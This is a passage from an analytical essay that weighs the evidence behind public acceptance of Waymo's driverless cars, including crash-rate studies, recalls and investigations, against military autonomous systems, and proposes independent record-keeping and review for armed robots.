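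Waymo itself says that deaths are too rare to compare yet, and a rough calculation supports this. In the cities where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the freeways. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would include about six. Waymo's comparison can include at most three, because every fatal crash also counts as a serious one, apart from any with missing police reports. But if all three were fatal, the 95% interval would run from 0.6 to 8.8, which includes the six expected at the human rate. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure is for a fleet with no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver caused a fatal pile-up in San Francisco that involved a stationary, empty Waymo.

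### What outsiders made of Waymo's figures

The human death rate comes from the most thorough outside check so far, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies have to report even tiny scrapes, so the three researchers read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They settled disagreements by majority or discussion, and left out the 78% of crashes that did not meet this standard.

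Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. But there were only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than people. In Austin, its overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human one. Teoh and colleagues caution that having fewer crashes than people does not by itself make a car "safe".

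Their human injury rates differ from Waymo's, and the comparison is instructive. These are crashes with injuries per million miles:

| City | Waymo cars to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Same, without the correction for unreported crashes | Human rate in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
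| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Without the correction, the human rates almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's estimate of the human rate is still 3.6 times as high as the IIHS one. Much of that gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS researchers averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but the 90% reduction it reports for San Francisco depends heavily on it. Compared with the IIHS rates, Waymo's cars still have 47% to 63% fewer injury crashes in all four cities, even though their count includes minor injuries that human drivers might not have reported. The conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver therefore looks solid, but the size of the advantage is much less certain.

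Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because there are fewer people to hurt when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied the mix of crashes instead of the rate, so it could include companies that publish no mileage. Among fairly severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbag crashes have fallen by a similar proportion, and that airbags go off even in empty cars. That is a good answer for its crash rate, but some of the reduction in injuries still comes from empty seats instead of better driving.

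Neither check is fully independent. Teoh and colleagues had to get the mileage data from Waymo, and both studies used crash descriptions that the companies wrote.

The results persuaded people with no obvious reason to favour Waymo. The institute's president accepted in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The association of state highway safety officials responded in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* by criticising people who expect driverless cars to be flawless but tolerate human drivers' record.

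### Recalls, investigations and the safety case

Waymo relies on a safety case, with acceptance criteria that each release must meet, to show that new software is safe enough. It says its crash data are not meant for this purpose. Outsiders can recompute the crash rates, but they depend largely on the company's description of the safety case. Waymo also says an outside audit found that its remote assistance, in which staff advise the car's software in unclear situations, follows industry best practice.

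Federal regulators have found problems that the crash rates did not reveal. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates and chains. In December, it recalled the software in about 3,000 because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The Austin school district had counted about 20 such incidents, some after a software fix. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 miles per hour. It also said an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14, an estimate based on its own model of a human driver. CBT News reported that recalls and federal scrutiny were continuing when the IIHS study appeared.

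The school bus incidents show a danger that crash records can miss, since a car can pass a stopped bus many times without a crash before a child steps out. The Austin district found the incidents with cameras on its buses, so it did not have to depend on Waymo's reports.

### What acceptance followed from

| Case | Evidence at the time | Could outsiders check the data? | How failures came out | Result |
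|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Years of exercises | No | Deaths in war, then a public summary | Stayed in service |
| X-62A | 21 flights | No | None reported | Tests continued |
| Drone boats | Demonstrations and trials | No | Mostly through reporters | One contract paused, buying continued |
| Uber | Road tests with a driver | No | A death | Business sold |
| Cruise | Over a million driverless miles | Partly | Regulators felt misled | Permits suspended |
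| Waymo | 271 million driverless miles | Yes | Crash reports, recalls, bus cameras | Still expanding |

Sample size alone does not explain these results. Kendall was ready to trust the X-62A's AI with weapons after 21 test flights and a ride, while Cruise lost its permits despite a record that seemed better than that of human drivers. Waymo got permission before it had a large sample. Teoh and colleagues report that it opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and drove 74,000 driverless miles there that year.

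Shared data mattered to the IIHS, whose researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company published enough mileage data. But the military buyers went ahead without publishing any data. A duty to report also does not guarantee complete reports, since Cruise filed incomplete crash reports under the same federal rules as Waymo.

Candour also has a mixed record. Cruise hid a failure, or seemed to, and lost its standing with its regulator within three weeks. Admitting failures did not obviously win anyone over, since Anduril wrote its frank account only after reporters had published theirs, and the navy kept ordering boats without discussing the accidents. Independent checks often came too late to affect the first decision. The Defense Science Board and the NTSB began work after people had died, and the IIHS study appeared when Waymo was already carrying passengers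 in several cities.

Six cases are too few to separate these influences, particularly as Waymo had a large sample, open data, outside checks and, apparently, better cars. The clearest difference between the cases is who was deciding. Military officials who wanted a weapon accepted demonstrations, researchers who had no use for the product wanted a rate they could calculate themselves, and regulators wanted to be sure they had heard about every serious failure.

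### Which lessons carry over to weapons?

Waymo's cars meet ordinary traffic every day, but an armed robot may go years without a fight. An army can still collect some of the same evidence by running the robot with its gun locked and recording whom it would have shot. Air defence units could do this with friendly aircraft in peacetime. Showing with 95% confidence that a system would wrongly fire on fewer than 1 flight in 20,000, roughly the rate in 2003, would take about 60,000 flights without a wrong decision. An area with 200 military flights a day would have that many in ten months. Such a test would not cover jamming or the confusion of a missile attack, but it would have been a fair test of the fault that killed the Tornado's crew.

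Independent checks are possible even when secrecy rules out public downloads of the data. Several reviewers with security clearances could separately judge each recorded encounter, as Teoh and colleagues did. The army would need to keep the kind of records they recommend for cars: one entry per incident, a standard scale of harm, the total exposure by place and month, and a note of whether a human or the machine was in control. It could then publish a summary, as the Pentagon did for Patriot.

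The reviewers should work from sensor recordings instead of reports by the unit that fired. In Jang's data, the companies left the airbag out of their descriptions of at least 20 of the 112 crashes where one had gone off. When an AI model was given the descriptions, its output also tended to match the companies' accounts. Contact data indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model's output matched that data in only seven of them. Soldiers who may have killed a civilian have an even stronger reason to describe events favourably. The Cruise case suggests that the complete recording should also go to an outside reviewer automatically within a day or two, before anyone decides which part to show.

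Weapons reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the system under review, like the footage from Austin's bus cameras. Hospital records, satellite images and reports from aid groups can reveal deaths that the weapon recorded as successful attacks, if someone outside the unit is assigned to compare them with the weapon's logs.

A long record is weaker evidence in war, though, because the enemy adapts to the weapon. Anduril says that electronic warfare early in the war in Ukraine left many drones with hit rates of only 10% to 15%, and that it then redesigned its own. A driverless car's record in Phoenix goes out of date when the software or the roads change, and the company usually knows when that happens, but a new jammer that a weapon's makers have never seen can put its record out of date overnight. Commanders therefore need a way to recognize from the first few failed missions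 that the old trials no longer apply, and the authority to ground every copy of the weapon while they find out why.
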